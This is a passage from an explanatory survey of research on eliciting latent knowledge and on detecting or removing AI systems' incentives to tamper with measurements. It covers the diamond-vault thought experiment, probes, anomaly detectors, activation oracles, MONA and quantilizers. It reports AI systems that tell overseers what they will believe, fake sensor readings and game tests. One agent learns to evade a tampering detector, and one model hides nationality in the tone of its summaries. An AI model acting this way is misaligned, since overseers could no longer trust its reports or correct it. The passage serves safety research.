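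The owners could also compare the reporter's answers about two nearly identical plans, one with a perfect screen and the other with a slightly crooked one. A reporter that reports tampering only in the second case looks suspicious. To avoid a penalty for inconsistency, a dishonest reporter would have to give consistent answers across many situations, which might take more computation than answering truthfully. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a dishonest reporter could sometimes appear consistent with little computation, but they call their argument for this "very far from watertight".

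Sam Marks, an entrant in the contest, developed the related idea of penalising reporters whose answers change sharply when the predictor's internal state changes only a little. For example, in a series of thefts, the screen could go up in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25, until it goes up between two frames of the video. A direct translator would report every theft, but a human simulator would stop reporting them once the screen became too fast to see, even though almost nothing in the room had changed from one theft to the next. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the penalty fails if the predictor stores its knowledge in something like sentences, because adding the word "not" barely alters a sentence but greatly changes what it describes.

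Other entrants suggested training a series of reporters alongside a predictor as it grows. The first predictor would be so simple that translation was the easiest way to answer, and each later reporter would need only a small adjustment. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest. The Center's counterexample is a predictor that develops a second, very different way of modelling the vault. Its reporter then needs new definitions, and adding a human simulator for the new part could be easier than learning them. The resulting reporter might answer honestly about some things and not others, depending on how the predictor happened to represent them.

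The Center received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but found counterexamples to all the main families of proposals. It had already considered most of the approaches.

### An impossibility theorem

These arguments are informal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem mathematically and proves that a large class of training methods can't guarantee a solution.

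They begin by separating truth from honesty. Let Y be the fact in question, D the system's answer and o what the system observes. An answer is *truthful* if D = Y. It is *honest* if it is the value that the system itself considers most probable:

D = arg max_y Pr_A(Y = y | o)

where Pr_A stands for the system's own probabilities. A football referee who trusts a linesman with a 99% accuracy record will sometimes make an honest call that is untrue. For a sufficiently capable system whose observations settle the question, the two coincide, because its best guess is always right. Rewarding true answers would then reward honesty, if only somebody could check them.

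Their main example is an AI that reads weather reports and answers questions about them. The station's wind gauge jams and from then on shows "no wind" in any weather. If somebody checks the answers against another station, a capable system that learns of the jam will ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

Now suppose the person grading the answers has only the jammed gauge and trusts it. Let E be the answer this grader believes. The system earns 1 point if D = E and 0 otherwise, so the average reward for an answer d is Pr(E = d | o). If wind is 80% likely given the rainfall and temperature, the honest answer is "wind", but the grader always gives the point to "no wind". Friedl and colleagues call a system that gives the answer the grader believes an *evaluation simulator*. The human simulator is the special case in which the grader is a person.

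Write the best guess about the fact and the best guess about the grader as

ŷ(o) = arg max_y Pr(Y = y | o)

ê(o) = arg max_y Pr(E = y | o)

Their Theorem 5.1 covers gauges that jam during training. If ê differs from ŷ in some training situation, the grader's mistakes are *learnable*, and every system that earns the maximum reward will give the dishonest answer in that situation. Purely random mistakes don't have this effect. If the grader misreads one report in ten by chance, a system that is sure of the weather still earns 0.9 on average by reporting it.

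Theorem 5.2 covers a gauge that works throughout training and jams afterwards. Let S be the set of training situations. The theorem states that if

- ê = ŷ everywhere in S,
- ê ≠ ŷ somewhere outside S, and
- the training method is indifferent between systems that do equally well on S,

then the method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. Perfect grading during training does not prevent this, because both kinds of system earn full marks.

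The proof depends mostly on the third condition. Friedl and colleagues define a method as indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. Given that definition, the proof only has to show that an evaluation simulator does as well in training as an honest system. Christiano and colleagues observed much the same about their two reporters. The theorem limits what developers can guarantee, but it doesn't estimate how often training would go wrong.

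In practice, training may strongly favor one of two equally successful reporters, because neural networks tend to learn simpler functions first, but nobody knows which. Developers can penalize complexity or computation to try to favor the reporter they want, and the theorem doesn't apply to a penalty that is known to work. It also doesn't cover ontology mismatch, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers use the same variables. Their proof is best read as a reason not to rely on cleaner labels alone.

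### Is the worst case worth worrying about?

Real predictors are not Bayes nets, and a breaker who needs only one possible failure will usually find one. The Center admits that such failures "may or may not come up in practice". Training a reporter on easy questions might be enough to produce a direct translator.

Christiano and colleagues reply that a method that works for systems at the human level may break down soon after they pass it, with little warning and no time to find another. They also think that a real predictor, however messy, will do some reasoning that resembles a Bayes net, so a method that fails on a Bayes net will probably fail on a real predictor too. Finally, they can test many methods on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

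These are good reasons to want a guarantee, but they aren't evidence that training would usually produce a human simulator. Some experiments suggest it might not. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Burns and colleagues, who trained strong models on the labels of weaker ones. The strong models corrected some of the weaker models' mistakes but copied others. Harris and colleagues suspect that models are most likely to copy systematic mistakes that follow a simple rule, such as agreeing with the user. Saying what a person would believe, as a human simulator does, may be another such rule.

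### Telling the model who is judging

In ordinary training, a model learns a judge's bias as if it were part of the task. Harris and colleagues attached a description of the judge to each training example so that the model could learn how answers should vary with the judge. After training, they gave the model a description of a better judge than any used in training and measured whether its answers improved.

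In one experiment, a user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model had to say whether it was correct. About half the answers were wrong. The model earned 1 point for correcting a wrong answer and s points for accepting it, where s varied from 0.5 to 1.5. A label in the prompt gave the judge's "suggestibility", from 33% for the lowest s to 100% for the highest. The final test used a label of 0%. The table gives averages over nine training runs for each method, and its middle column shows the share of all problems.

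| Training | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| With shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| With correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The original model accepted nearly everything, and only training on correct labels changed this. Even then, only six of the nine runs learned to follow the label. The other three still tended to accept everything, as the original model had.

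The rewards also made the task easier than it seems. Since s averaged 1, a model without labels earned as much on average by accepting a wrong answer as by correcting it. With labels, the model could learn that correcting earned a higher reward whenever the figure was below 67%, as it was in half of the training examples. The 0% label then required it to go further in a direction that training had already rewarded. The vault's owners, by contrast, have no examples in which a judge was not fooled by the perfect screen.

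In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on labelled political answers written from four viewpoints, two progressive and two conservative, and tested it with a label that asked for an unbiased answer. Another model judged 64.8% of the pairs of answers to be even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. Before this training, the model scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop caused by the biased data. Closely related models wrote the training answers and judged the results, which may have raised the score.

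The Alignment Research Center had already objected to this approach in 2022, when it discussed proposals to number judges by quality and train on the numbers. A model trained on judges 1 to 10 might learn how the data was produced, including which judges existed. Asked for the verdict of judge 1,000, it could treat the number as a typo and might give an answer unrelated to the truth. Harris and colleagues accept that a model might discount an implausible judge. They expect it to answer, to some extent, as if the description were true, but they are unsure. Neither experiment tested a question that the model could answer and its judges could not.

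### What if the predictor does not know?

All these methods assume that the predictor internally distinguishes a real diamond from a picture of one. The Alignment Research Center later questioned this assumption in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, using an example from number theory.

The Fermat test is a quick way to check whether a number n is prime. You pick a random number a smaller than n and divide aⁿ by n. If the remainder is a, then n passes. Every prime passes, and almost every other number fails, but a few numbers that aren't prime pass for every choice of a. These are called *Carmichael numbers*, and the smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

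Consider a search for a number greater than 3 that is divisible by 3 and always passes the Fermat test. No prime meets these conditions, so the search will end at a composite number like 561. In the same way, a planner that has to get good footage from a vault it can't protect will end up choosing a plan that uses the screen. No step of the Fermat test distinguishes 561 from a prime, so examining the steps more closely would not help.

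A predictor might forecast good footage both when the diamond is safe and when a screen in front of the camera shows a fake image of it, for different reasons, with no practical way to tell from the predictor's workings which reason applied. The Alignment Research Center calls its own 2021 proposals "complete non-starters" in that case. The proposals are all meant to make honest answers score best in training, but gradient descent can't find an honest reporter if no efficient one exists.

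This possibility is speculative, since the Center had no example of two clearly different mechanisms that are impossible to tell apart efficiently. Even for primes, mathematicians eventually found quick tests that reject Carmichael numbers, though not until the 1970s, and there is no known automatic way to derive such a test from the Fermat test. The Center hoped to prove that sufficiently different mechanisms can always be told apart. The post gives about a 20% chance that some version of this is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

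The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved away from training reporters with better questions and penalties. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the normal reason the diamond appears on camera, then testing whether that reason still applies to a new plan. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), the Center reorganised its research that year around the more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. Its latest overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes rapid technical progress since then. An outside critique, *ARC's research agenda*, identifies one concrete result. That result is for simple networks with random weights, whereas a predictor for the vault would have learned its weights from data.

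## Can tampering be recognised from a model's internal activity?

A reporter has to answer any question the vault's owners might ask about the room. A narrower task is to determine only whether a good set of readings is genuine. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) calls this *measurement tampering detection*.

The predictor forecasts several yes-or-no readings. In the vault, these might be whether the camera shows a diamond, whether the scale shows the right weight and whether the alarm stayed silent. The developers have a *trusted set* of simple cases, which they understand well enough to rule out tampering. In the remaining cases, the *untrusted set*, they know the readings but not the outcomes. When every reading in an untrusted case is good, the detector has to distinguish a plan that succeeded from one that faked them all.

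The trusted set alone can't show whether a detector recognises tampering. A detector that only repeats the sensor readings, much like a human simulator, would be right about every trusted case but would be wrong whenever the readings were faked.

Roger and colleagues score detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen real success as more likely to be genuine than a randomly chosen fake. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

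### Four datasets

In the dataset closest to the SmartVault, the vault is a short computer program with a list that contains a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few commands, and three readings then give the greatest shine in the list, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed list includes the word "Diamond". In one fake success, before the robber removes the diamond, the protector adds a rock that is just as hard and changes the program so that the shine always reads 5 and the printed list always mentions a diamond.

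| Dataset | Outcome | Readings | How fakes arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault programs | Is the diamond still in the list? | Shine, hardness, printed list | Commands add decoys or change the functions that inspect the list |
| Stories | Will an AI really earn its target profit? | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a phone call and the transactions | The AI plans to deceive the auditor |
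| Altered texts | Does a text meet the last condition on a list? | Whether the altered text has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Other conditions trigger similar alterations |
| Function tests | Is a function correct? | Results of 5 to 10 tests | An incorrect function passes every test |

The last dataset is closer to gaming than to tampering. A function that should add two numbers but only doubles the first will pass if it is tested on 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, and the test results accurately reflect what it returned.

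Roger and colleagues created the fakes by hand or with a language model, so no planner had searched for them. In the vault programs, fakes made up 10% of the untrusted training examples and real successes made up 40%.

### Learning from failed attempts

For each dataset, Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the readings. They then recorded its internal activity on each example as a list of numbers, z, and trained a *probe*, a simple formula that turns this list into a score:

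score = w · z + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The difficulty is choosing examples to train on when nobody knows which successes are fake.

Roger and colleagues' best method, *probing for evidence of tampering*, uses cases where the readings disagree. If the printed list mentions a diamond but the hardness reading shows there isn't one, something has probably faked the first reading and failed to fake the second. The probe learns to tell such cases from trusted ones. The researchers then apply it to cases where all the readings are good, hoping that successful tampering produces internal activity similar to that of failed tampering.

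Another method trains a probe to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones, on the assumption that the model's internal activity is more unusual for fakes than for real successes. A third removes from z the direction that separates good readings from bad ones, so that a probe trained on the trusted set can't simply reproduce the readings. The last method, *exclusion fine-tuning*, retrains the model to predict whether all the readings are good, leaving out some untrusted examples so that this prediction might depend on the diamond and not on signs of tampering.

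Roger and colleagues compared these methods with simple baselines, such as training only on the trusted set. They also trained a probe on the true outcomes, which real developers wouldn't have, to set a ceiling on performance. On the vault programs, four methods beat the baselines, though the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to the ceiling. On the stories, the ceiling was almost perfect and no method came close to it. Probing for evidence of tampering also beat the baselines on the altered texts. On the function tests, no method clearly beat the baselines, partly because the model was poor at predicting the test results.

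Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) reused two of the datasets in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Probing for evidence of tampering was still the best method, scoring 0.985 on the vault programs and 0.961 on the stories, compared with 0.95 and 0.86 in the original experiments. They suspect that the increase comes from details such as the order of the training data, and they warn against comparing the two sets of results directly. If such details can change a score by 0.10, small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better than another.

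Their own method, ACE, trains two classifiers to agree on the trusted set. It then finds the untrusted cases where they disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently on those cases. Ideally, one classifier tracks the diamond and the other tracks the readings. ACE came within 0.01 of the best score on the vault programs and clearly beat the baselines on the stories. Because it doesn't use any untrusted readings, it might work even against a planner so skilled that its tampering never fails visibly. However, the developers have to guess how often the two classifiers should disagree, and the classifiers may end up disagreeing about something irrelevant.

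### Why tampering might be easier to detect than other secrets

Roger and colleagues give two reasons to expect this problem to be easier than eliciting knowledge in general. The first is that failed tampering can leave evidence. If a plan takes over only one of two cameras, the two videos won't match. A plan that fails without tampering usually produces bad readings on both.

The second reason is that good readings can agree because of different causes. When the diamond is safe, its presence causes the camera image, the weight on the scale and the alarm's silence. When a plan fakes all three, something else must make them agree, and an accurate predictor may represent that difference internally. Both reasons apply only when the sensors provide more than a single yes-or-no reading, although one video can contain enough detail.

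The altered texts and the function tests contain no cases where failed tampering leaves strong evidence. Roger and colleagues don't know whether their methods did badly on these two datasets for that reason or because of weaknesses that would also matter in practice. A brittle tampering plan would also leave no such evidence, because any change would stop the tampering altogether.

Signs of attempted tampering can also mislead the owners. If a thief tries to fake the footage and the planner's commands stop him, the predictor's activity may still show the attempt, even though the readings are accurate. A detector that rejects this plan would penalise the planner for protecting the camera.

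A broader objection is that few important tasks have several measurements that are reliable without tampering. Running a power station is an exception, because its owners can measure the electricity it delivers in many ways. For a research project that will take years to prove its worth, there may be no set of early measurements that is good enough. A system could then do poor work that looks good without interfering with the measurements, and a perfect tampering detector would find nothing wrong. It would also find nothing wrong with the plan that welds the vault's door shut.

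### Looking for an unusual cause

Probing for evidence of tampering requires examples of failed tampering, but *mechanistic anomaly detection* can work with normal cases alone. The Alignment Research Center wanted to avoid having to identify which of the predictor's variables represent the diamond or understand all of its reasoning. With this method, the owners would only need to know whether the camera shows a diamond for the usual reason.

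A simple version works as follows:

1. Run the predictor on trusted cases and record its internal activity, z, for each one.
2. Calculate the average activity, μ, and the covariance, Σ, which describes how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together.
3. When a new plan has good predicted readings, record z again and measure how far it is from normal.
4. Flag the plan if the distance exceeds a threshold.

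A common choice for the third step is the *Mahalanobis distance*:

d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Suppose one internal number tracks the light in the room and another tracks how brightly the diamond shines in the footage. Both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation in normal footage is 0.9. With a bright room and a bright diamond, both numbers might be 2, which gives a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1 from the average. If the lights go out and a screen keeps showing a bright diamond, the numbers might be −2 and 2. Each number is as far from its average as before, but the combination is unusual, so the distance rises to 8.9.

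This calculation is only a rough substitute for the explanation the Alignment Research Center wants. A new but honest plan can produce unusual activity, and a screen can produce ordinary-looking activity. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, a novelty score did no better than guessing, because the search had selected forecasts that looked normal.

### Models with a deliberate flaw

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested the idea on models that researchers made unreliable on purpose. A *quirky* model answers correctly when a question mentions Alice, but uses a faulty rule of thumb when it mentions Bob. The detector learns what is normal from easy questions that mention Alice, then has to pick out the Bob cases among hard questions.

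A detector could get a perfect score on the original version just by noticing the name, according to the *mad research update* from EleutherAI, the research group where two of the three authors work. Johnston and colleagues therefore replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each and tested the detectors on names not in the trusted set. Detection became harder on most kinds of question.

The table gives average AUROC scores across the detectors they tried, for four of the ten kinds of question:

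| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Detection was usually good on arithmetic and inconsistent elsewhere. On city populations, the same methods worked well for one model but did no better than guessing for the other, although both had learned the faulty rule. Developers of a new system would have little basis for predicting which result they would get.

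Using several detectors helped less than one might hope. Scores based on the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those from another measure of unusual activity, so the two mostly made the same mistakes. Johnston and colleagues also measured how much the answer changed when they altered parts of the model's activity, which is closer to testing what caused the answer. These scores were more independent but less accurate overall, and simply combining them with the others didn't help.

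For Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.83 on questions where Bob's rule happened to give the right answer and 0.79 on questions where it gave a wrong one. The detector was therefore responding to a different way of answering, or perhaps a different kind of name, rather than to the mistake itself. A similar detector in the vault might flag a plan that puts up a screen even when the diamond stays safe, and the owners would probably welcome that alarm.

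### What false alarms cost

The number of false alarms depends on the detector's threshold as well as its AUROC. The table shows how AUROC relates to false alarms if the detector's suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width for honest and tampering plans. The AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.74 are the Mahalanobis detector's averages for Mistral and Llama.

| AUROC | Tampering caught if 1% of honest plans trigger an alarm | Tampering caught if 5% do |
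|---|---|---|
| 0.985 | 77% | 92% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.82 | 15% | 36% |
| 0.74 | 8% | 23% |

In the vault, a false alarm means giving up a good plan. Suppose a new plan is worth 0.95 if it doesn't tamper with the sensors and 0.05 if it does, and the owners have a familiar plan worth 0.80. If p is the chance that the new plan tampers, its expected value is 0.95 − 0.90p, so the owners should reject it when p is above about 17%.

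Suppose 1% of good-looking plans tamper and the detector has an AUROC of 0.95. At the threshold that flags 5% of honest plans, a flagged plan has a 13% chance of tampering, so on average the owners would do better to run it. At the stricter threshold, the chance is 34% and they should reject the plan, but the detector will miss half of the tampering plans. If the detector's AUROC is 0.74, a plan flagged at the stricter threshold has only a 7% chance of tampering, so an alarm shouldn't change the owners' decision.

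A planner may also find plans that the detector misses. With an AUROC of 0.95, tampering plans are on average 2.33 standard deviations more suspicious than honest ones. But if the planner compares 1,000 tampering plans whose suspicion scores are independent, the least suspicious will be about 3.24 standard deviations below their average, which makes it less suspicious than 82% of honest plans. The planner would choose it if the owners had made low suspicion part of the planner's score. Variations on a single trick would probably get similar suspicion scores, so a real search might gain less. Roger and colleagues didn't test their detectors against plans chosen to avoid detection, and they recommend doing so.

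### Putting internal activity into words

A flag gives the owners no idea what is wrong. An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's internal activity as input and answers questions about it in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle from a copy of the model it was meant to read. They put placeholder symbols in the oracle's prompt and added the recorded activity, v, to the oracle's own activity, h, at those positions:

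h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The added activity is scaled to be as large as the oracle's own. The oracles were trained on about a million examples, with tasks that included answering questions about a model's instructions, judging whether a statement was true, and predicting the words just before or after a passage.

The researchers then tested the oracles on models that others had trained to keep secrets. In one test, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads internal activity. On hidden instructions, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The oracles' training had included no activity from retrained models, so they had learned something more general than their training tasks. But in one of three secret-keeping tests, having the model complete a phrase such as "The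 secret is" worked better, and that method needs no access to internal activity.

If the vault's owners asked an oracle whether the diamond was still there, the oracle would be a reporter, so the earlier doubts about reporters would apply. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a related difficulty in testing oracles, which is that an oracle may reconstruct the text the other model was reading and answer from that, much as a human simulator answers from the footage. Such an oracle could do well when the text contains the answer but fail when only the model's internal activity does.

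An oracle may also fail to mention something that is there. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. It distinguishes whether information is present in a model's activity from whether an oracle can put it into words. So if an oracle didn't mention a screen, the owners couldn't treat that as evidence that there wasn't one.

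*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses no labelled answers. One language model is trained to describe internal activity and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Both are rewarded for an accurate reconstruction. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's internal activity represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The training gives the describing model no human judgements to imitate, but it doesn't directly reward true descriptions. A description might leave out the missing diamond if that fact has little effect on the reconstruction.

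In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. The team has also put more effort into investigating incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

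All these experiments used language models. Developers could apply probes and anomaly detectors to a robot's predictor too, since both need only lists of internal numbers. An activation oracle would be harder to adapt, because a copy of a video predictor can't answer questions in words. If the predictor had discarded the difference between a diamond and a picture of one when compressing its observations, none of these methods could recover it.

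## Can a system be built that gains nothing from tampering?

Critics, reporters and probes are designed to detect tampering by a planner that gains from it. A designer could instead try to remove the gain. The vault's planner chooses the screen because its score depends only on the footage and it searches until it finds the plan with the best footage. The designer can therefore change what the score depends on or limit how hard the planner searches.

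### Scoring beliefs instead of readings

In response to Ring and Orseau's delusion box, Hibbard (2012) proposed in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent use a learned model of its environment to infer the state of the world, and score that state instead of its observations. In the vault example, a plan's score would depend on the predictor's probability that the diamond is still in the room. If the predictor represents the theft behind the screen, the screen plan's score falls from 0.99 to about 0.05, and the lock-down plan scores highest.

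Hibbard's main example is a tiny world of three switches that mostly follow a repeating pattern. The agent sees two of them and earns a point at each step for guessing the third, which copies the previous setting of one of the visible switches. The agent can also replace what it sees with anything. As long as it sees the real switches, it can always guess correctly. But one visible switch has a 1% chance at each step of going the wrong way, so an agent that could no longer see the switches would gradually lose track. After 100 steps, it would be right only about 66% of the time. Hibbard proves that the agent will not replace what it sees.

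The result depends on that 1%. If the pattern were perfectly regular, an agent that had learned it would lose nothing by blinding itself. Hibbard also doesn't show that the approach works for agents in general, only that it works in particular examples.

Everitt and colleagues identify two conditions for belief-based scoring to work. The first is that the scorer must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. One predictor might store 90% confidence that the diamond is safe as (0.9, 0.1), and its replacement might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A scorer built for the original predictor would interpret the replacement's belief as 90% confidence that the diamond is not safe. An agent that foresees this may try to prevent updates to its predictor. Everitt and colleagues remove this incentive with a design that plans as if its present predictor will guide all its later actions.

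A scorer that reads beliefs is a kind of reporter, so it removes the gain from tampering only if it is a direct translator rather than a human simulator. Hibbard assumes some algorithm can match a description such as "John Smith is healthy" to the right part of a learned model. Finding such an algorithm is the problem that work on eliciting latent knowledge has yet to solve.

The second condition is that some possible reading must reveal the outcome. If the screen will stay up forever and nobody will open the vault, a predictor trained only on readings can forecast them perfectly without tracking the diamond. If the owners might look inside next year, tracking the diamond helps it forecast later readings. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent only when the task is clearly complete, which gives it an incentive to produce evidence of completion.

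### Why keeping the present scorer is not enough

An agent that can reach its own scoring program might rewrite it to give the maximum score for everything. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that such an agent should judge its predicted futures by the reward function it has now. If fₜ is the reward function in force at time t and Sₜ the state of the world, the agent maximises

Σ f_now(Sₜ) instead of Σ fₜ(Sₜ)

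The agent then gains nothing by rewriting the function. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-reward-function optimisation*. They illustrate it with a grid in which the agent's program mistakenly rewards rocks, while its user wants diamonds. The program is corrected if the agent visits the user, but the agent can also change the settings itself.

| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
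| It maximises whatever reward arrives | Makes the program reward both, and collects rocks and diamonds |
| It uses the present function and considers how a change would affect its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| It uses the present function and ignores how a change would affect its later actions | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

The third design behaves as intended here, but it does not protect the sensors. A real scoring program receives an observation Oₜ, not the state, so the agent maximises Σ f_now(Oₜ). The vault's planner already keeps its scorer fixed while it plans, and it still chooses the screen. Everitt and colleagues therefore treat tampering with the scorer and tampering with the sensors as separate problems, and suggest combining current-reward-function optimisation with belief-based scoring.

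They also point out that a scorer with a record of every action could reward only one approved sequence. But anyone who could write that scorer could program the sequence directly.

### Asking about a different action

Another approach trains the agent on a supervisor's approval while preventing an action from influencing its own rating. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other. Training then strengthens or weakens only the rated action.

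Suppose an agent chooses between working, which deserves an approval of 1, and tampering, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating the agent receives. It currently chooses each half the time.

| Action rated | Average rating if it is also the action taken | Average rating if the action taken is drawn separately |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Tampering | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

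In the last column, tampering raises both ratings by the same amount, so working keeps its true lead of 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that this kind of corruption does not change the average training update.

The proof assumes that tampering raises every rating equally. If it added 10 only to ratings of tampering, tampering would average 5 in the last column and working only 1. But working would still have the higher average if the agent tampered less than 10% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a weaker guarantee of this kind holds more generally. The supervisor must also be able to judge an action's long-term consequences without seeing them.

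The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores each rating as the distance between two blocks, so the agent can change a rating by pushing or throwing the blocks.

| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards and a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
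| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards had no reason to tamper, so its 6% tampering rate probably came from bumping into the blocks. Decoupled approval matched that rate but lost about 7% of the return. With a different learning algorithm, Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. The agent that trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

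The supervisor in these experiments was a network that had already learned the task from secure rewards. The vault's owners have no such expert.

### Approval without seeing the results

In the apple experiment, approval of the action taken reduced tampering even without decoupling. The agent threw a block when it came across one, but it didn't go looking for blocks, because training gave it no credit for rewards that came later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, build a method on this effect. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it. MONA credits an action a in situation s only with

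r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing its results. Suppose the vault's system can raise a screen today and get good footage from tomorrow onwards. Ordinary training would credit the screen with tomorrow's footage. MONA would reinforce it only if the owners thought that raising a screen was a good idea. The system would still have a reason to make the screen sound useful.

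Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that almost any program would pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on tests kept out of training.

In the second, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then made a decision from the summary. Discrimination scored best, because nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described an English applicant's finances more gloomily than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed this. With MONA, the model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

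The third setting resembles the vault. An agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. The agent can block the camera first, then push in two boxes and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original experiment's data, that the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training. After MONA, it cheated in none and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

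That figure depends on approval from an overseer who already knows the right behaviour. Heath replaced this overseer with a learned one. In the best run, the agent still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have needed more training.

MONA also fails if the overseer relies on results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading each summary. The hidden signals returned because the copy also responded to them.

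The main drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn a good strategy if the overseer can't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. In 2025 they advised against using MONA in the systems of the time because the risks were still limited.

MONA also doesn't prevent tampering that takes a single step. The planner in Christiano and colleagues' vault chooses all its actions at once, so a complete tampering plan counts as one step, and MONA would change nothing. The owners could divide plans into steps small enough to judge, but they would then lose many of the plans that people can't follow, which were their reason for building the planner.

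### Choosing from the top fraction

A designer who has to use a flawed score can limit how strongly the planner selects for it. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the *quantilizer*, a design by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of ordinary plans, such as those people would make, each weighted by how likely people are to choose it. It ranks these plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

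Let D(a) be the probability that the ordinary process chooses plan a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. Discarding everything below the top fraction multiplies the remaining probabilities by 1/q, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

If h(a) is the harm that plan a does, and harm is never negative, then

E_Q[h] = Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) h(a) = E_D[h] / q

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of ordinary plans, even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. With q = 0.01, that is at most 100 times as high, so if one ordinary plan in a million tampers, the chance that the quantilizer picks a plan that tampers is at most one in 10,000.

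The planner gives up some performance in return. In the earlier example where scores are half value and half error, a plan from the top 1% is worth about 1.88 on average, compared with 2.29 for the best of 1,000 plans and 0 for an ordinary one.

The bound is useless if harmful plans are already common. If 1% of ordinary plans tamper and q is 0.01, the bound on the chance of tampering is 100%. Tampering is then certain if the tampering plans outscore all the others, because they make up the entire top 1%.

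*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) applies this to a plan's total value. If scores never understate a plan's value, and ordinary plans do an average of k in harm that the scores miss, the quantilizer's expected value is at least its average score minus k/q. The table uses scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and sets k = 0.01.

| Fraction q | Average score | Most hidden harm on average | Guaranteed value |
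|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
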